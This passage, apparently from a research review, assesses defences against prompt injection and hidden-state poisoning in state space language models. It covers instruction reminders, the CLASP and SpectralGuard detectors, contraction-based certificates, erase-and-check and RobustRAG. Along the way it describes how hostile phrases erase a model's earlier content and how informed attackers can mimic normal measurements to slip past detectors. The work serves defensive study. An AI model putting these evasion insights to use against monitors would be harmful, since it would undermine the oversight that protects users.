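| Both | 0.208 | 0.119 | 4.5 |

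Without an attack, the reminder raised accuracy by 1.7 points and the warning lowered it by 2.5, both small differences given that each figure has a sampling error of about three points. The evidence for the reminder is somewhat better under attack, where it raised accuracy with all seven phrases, by an average of almost four points. But the seven tests used the same abstracts, so they are not independent. Adding the reminder to a prompt that already contained the warning made no difference under attack. With the warning, accuracy fell only slightly under attack, but this is partly because it started lower.

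A reminder cannot restore facts that a phrase has erased, because it does not repeat the abstract. It may instead make the model more likely to answer the question rather than treat the exchange as finished. Pythia, which has no hidden state to protect, also scored higher under attack with the reminder, averaging 0.086 instead of 0.053. That gain is small, but it is consistent with the reminder having a general effect on how the models answer.

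Mamba and Pythia were not trained to follow instructions, so one would expect both to respond weakly. SmolLM3 and Jamba were, but they answered almost perfectly without added instructions and had little room to improve. The results for the hybrid Nemotron-3-Nano are more informative, because the fake spam warning still lowered its score sharply even though all its reported scores come from prompts with the reminder.

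One defence against prompt injection is to repeat the user's instruction after the untrusted data. This should help most in models that follow the nearest instruction, particularly if the repeated instruction is in a new user turn. But according to Le Mercier and colleagues, the 2024 Open-Prompt-Injections benchmark study compared several defences and found none sufficient.

Repetition can also change which part of the data a model uses. In the layout tests by Behera and colleagues, putting the question both before and after the documents made a state space model benefit much more from early evidence. That would help a user whose reliable document comes first, but it could equally help an attacker who controls the first document. If the order is flexible, an application could put the outsider's document before the trusted text, so that a hostile phrase would have little earlier text to erase.

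### Detectors that use a model's internal activity

CLASP screens a document before the main language model processes it. It runs the text through a separate copy of Mamba and records the output of the model's blocks at each token. This extends the earlier finding that large block norms accompany low scores on RoBench-25. A norm reduces 5,120 numbers to one, but CLASP also records 13 individual dimensions that are unusually active on hostile tokens. Together with summary statistics from 26 blocks, these give 409 measurements per token. A classifier built from decision trees uses them to estimate how likely each token is to be hostile, and CLASP flags the document if any estimate exceeds a threshold.

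Le Mercier and colleagues tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés. They made three versions of each: one unchanged, one with one or two hostile phrases at random positions, and one with harmless phrases at the same positions. The harmless phrases prevent the classifier from succeeding merely by detecting inserted text. The main results use the 200 most informative measurements.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are hostile, with recall, the share of hostile documents that the detector flags. CLASP's F1 was 99.3% for phrases in its training data and averaged 96.9% when the researchers left one phrase out of training. They also divided the 15 phrases into three groups by structure and tested each group after training on the other two. The average F1 fell to 91.6%, and the lowest score for a group was 82.2%.

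Those figures may be optimistic for new attacks, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in each setting, apparently using the same documents they tested on. A company facing an unknown attack could not do this. The researchers also tested only résumés, included no phrases in other languages and assumed that the attacker did not know about CLASP.

It is unclear whether CLASP detects memory loss or hostile wording. Its classifier receives one token's measurements at a time, which the researchers argue stops it from memorising whole phrases. But Mamba's output at each token depends on earlier tokens, so the measurements can still carry information about the phrase. The hostile set also includes a fake spam warning, and most of the apparent effect of such a warning on Mamba in RoBench-25 came from a scoring error. CLASP may therefore be partly detecting suspicious text.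 That can still be useful, but it may miss harmless-looking phrases that damage recall, such as the fake answer that promised to keep the earlier content.

SpectralGuard, described in a single-author preprint by Bonetto, monitors the recurrent model itself. It records the largest transition factor at each token, on the theory that an attack on memory has to lower it. The simplest version monitors one layer. The main version combines measurements from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M, a small model, and adds about 15% to processing time. In a test with 250 hostile and 250 harmless texts, the main version achieved an F1 of 0.961. Its F1 fell to 0.842 against an attacker who knew about the detector and imitated normal measurements.

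The next table compares the two detectors, although they were tested on different texts. The last column shows the share of flagged texts that would be hostile if 1% of all texts were hostile.

| Detector and test | Hostile texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Flagged texts that are hostile at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASP, known phrases | 99.4% | 0.4% | 71% |
| CLASP, one phrase left out | 96.3% | about 1% | about 45% |
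| CLASP, hardest group left out | 82.6% | 9.2% | 8% |
| SpectralGuard, unaware attacker | 98.0% | 6.0% | 14% |
| SpectralGuard, informed attacker | 80.0% | 10.0% | 7% |

If attacks were this rare, most of CLASP's alarms would be false when the attacks were unfamiliar. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary résumés may be lower than the table suggests, because half of the harmless test documents contained phrases that resembled attacks. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review flagged résumés, since CLASP's errors often involve semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I" and could penalise certain writing styles. CLASP could also be too slow for long prompts. At 1,032 tokens a second, it would take just over a second to process an average résumé but about four minutes to process a prompt of 256,000 tokens.

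SpectralGuard's results warrant more caution, partly because of the test texts. Bonetto describes the harmless texts as Wikipedia text and the hostile ones as text with shuffled words. In the single-layer experiments on Mamba-130M, the largest transition factor averaged 0.9086 for harmless texts and 0.9090 for hostile ones, so the hostile texts did not lower it. They evidently differed from Bonetto's optimised attacks, which lowered it sharply. The multi-layer detector may have learned to distinguish shuffled text from normal text without detecting any loss of memory.

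The single-layer version had no practical use. It flagged 67% of harmless texts, and its F1 was 0.619. Flagging every text would give a higher F1, 0.667, on a set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless texts.

Bonetto also reports experiments meant to show that low factors cause memory loss. Capping the largest factor at 0.99 in a single layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%. This drop is surprisingly large, since elsewhere in the preprint the average factor on ordinary prompts was 0.98 and accuracy was 72%. The cap may have disrupted the model in some other way.

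The preprint also claims that attackers face a trade-off between damage and stealth, but the reported figures for one family of attacks show the opposite. As the drop in the factor grew from 0.08 to 0.56, a word-based detector's score for recognising the attack fell from 0.91 to 0.70, where 0.5 means guessing. An informed attacker might therefore be able to increase both damage and stealth, at least over that range.

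SpectralGuard reached an F1 of 0.891 on the hybrid model Zamba2. The average factor was 0.294 for ordinary text and 0.256 for attack text, so the default alarm threshold of 0.30 would probably have flagged much of the ordinary text. Bonetto used a threshold of 0.271 instead. A user would need to calibrate the detector for each model.

### A guarantee against small changes

A detection score covers only the attacks tested, so some researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can change a classifier's answer. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) does this for a simple linear state space classifier with a fixed transition matrix A.

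The attacker may shift every number in each token's vector by up to δ. At each token, the classifier multiplies the error already in its state by at most ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. It then adds a new error of up to δ‖B‖, where B is the matrix that converts tokens for the state and ‖B‖ is the same kind of sum. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the total error in any component can never exceed

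δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖).

If δ‖B‖ is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when ‖A‖ is 0.9 and 1 when ‖A‖ is 0.99. The classifier's answer is certified when its score is too far from the decision boundary for any permitted error to change the answer. Thapliyal added a training penalty for values of ‖A‖ above 1, which raised the certified share of a set of online comments from 41% to 59%.

This condition is sufficient for certification, but the paper is wrong to call it the exact threshold, because some classifiers that violate it can also be certified. For example, a matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has a norm of 1.5, but applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, and the total error stays bounded.

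Thapliyal also trained a larger state space classifier to detect jailbreaks. It flagged 99.4% of harmful prompts from AdvBench and 98.8% from HarmBench, two collections it had not been trained on. Logistic regression on the average of each prompt's token vectors did at least as well, and it has no positional bias because an average ignores word order. The larger classifier's supposed advantage is its guarantee, which has been proved only for the simple linear version.

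The certificate also doesn't cover the attacks that exploit positional bias most directly. It applies to small shifts in existing tokens, but inserting a phrase or replacing a row of pixels makes large changes in one place. If ‖A‖ is 0.9, a shift of 0.01 at every token moves the state by at most 0.1, but a change of 2 at the last token alone can move it by 2.

Contraction also conflicts with polarization. Contraction makes errors fade by making all old content fade, which causes recency bias, whereas a polarized component preserves both old content and old errors. If each of 1,000 tokens shifts that component by 0.01, the total error can reach 10. A designer would have to decide whether small errors throughout the input or large changes near its end are the greater threat.

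### Deleting tokens and checking again

Another kind of guarantee covers inserted tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, a method for protecting a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. An attacker might add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the filter labels it harmless. Erase-and-check deletes different sets of tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on the original and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

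If the deletions cover every place where the attacker could have added tokens, one of the shortened versions must be the original harmful request. So if the filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests, the full procedure catches at least 95% of them after the attack, whatever tokens the attacker chose.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on what the defender knows about where the hostile tokens are. The table gives this number for a prompt of n = 100 tokens with up to d = 10 hostile ones.

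| Possible position of hostile tokens | Number of versions | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 11 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + Σ (n − k + 1), for k from 1 to d | 956 |
| Scattered anywhere | Σ C(n, k), for k from 0 to d | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. At a thousand checks a second, the last case would take about 600 years. Keeping outside text in a known place therefore greatly reduces the computation this defence needs, even if it also lets the attacker know where their text will appear.

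False alarms increase with the number of checks, because one mistaken "harmful" label is enough to reject a prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 11 checks would reject about 10% of harmless prompts and 956 would reject nearly all. The shortened versions overlap heavily, so the filter's errors on them are not independent and the real increase should be smaller.

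The guarantee applies when a user disguises a harmful request. It does not directly apply to indirect prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless and the attacker's text contains the harmful instruction. Deleting that text leaves a harmless prompt, so checking what remains does not help the filter detect the attack. Hidden state poisoning poses the same problem, because deleting the attacker's text leaves an ordinary document. A defence for these cases would have to compare the model's answers across versions of the prompt.

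Later methods avoid checking every possible deletion. SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. It needs far fewer runs, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about how easily random changes break the hostile text. Token-level detectors such as PISanitizer and CommandSans, both from 2025, search for the hostile tokens, so they can protect a model only from text they recognise.

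RobustRAG, a 2024 method from Xiang and colleagues, more directly addresses the problem of one hostile source among many. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. Because the model never processes two passages together, a hostile passage cannot overwrite information from another or gain influence by coming last. The method can certify some answers when the attacker controls only a few passages, but it is less suitable for questions that require combining facts from several passages.
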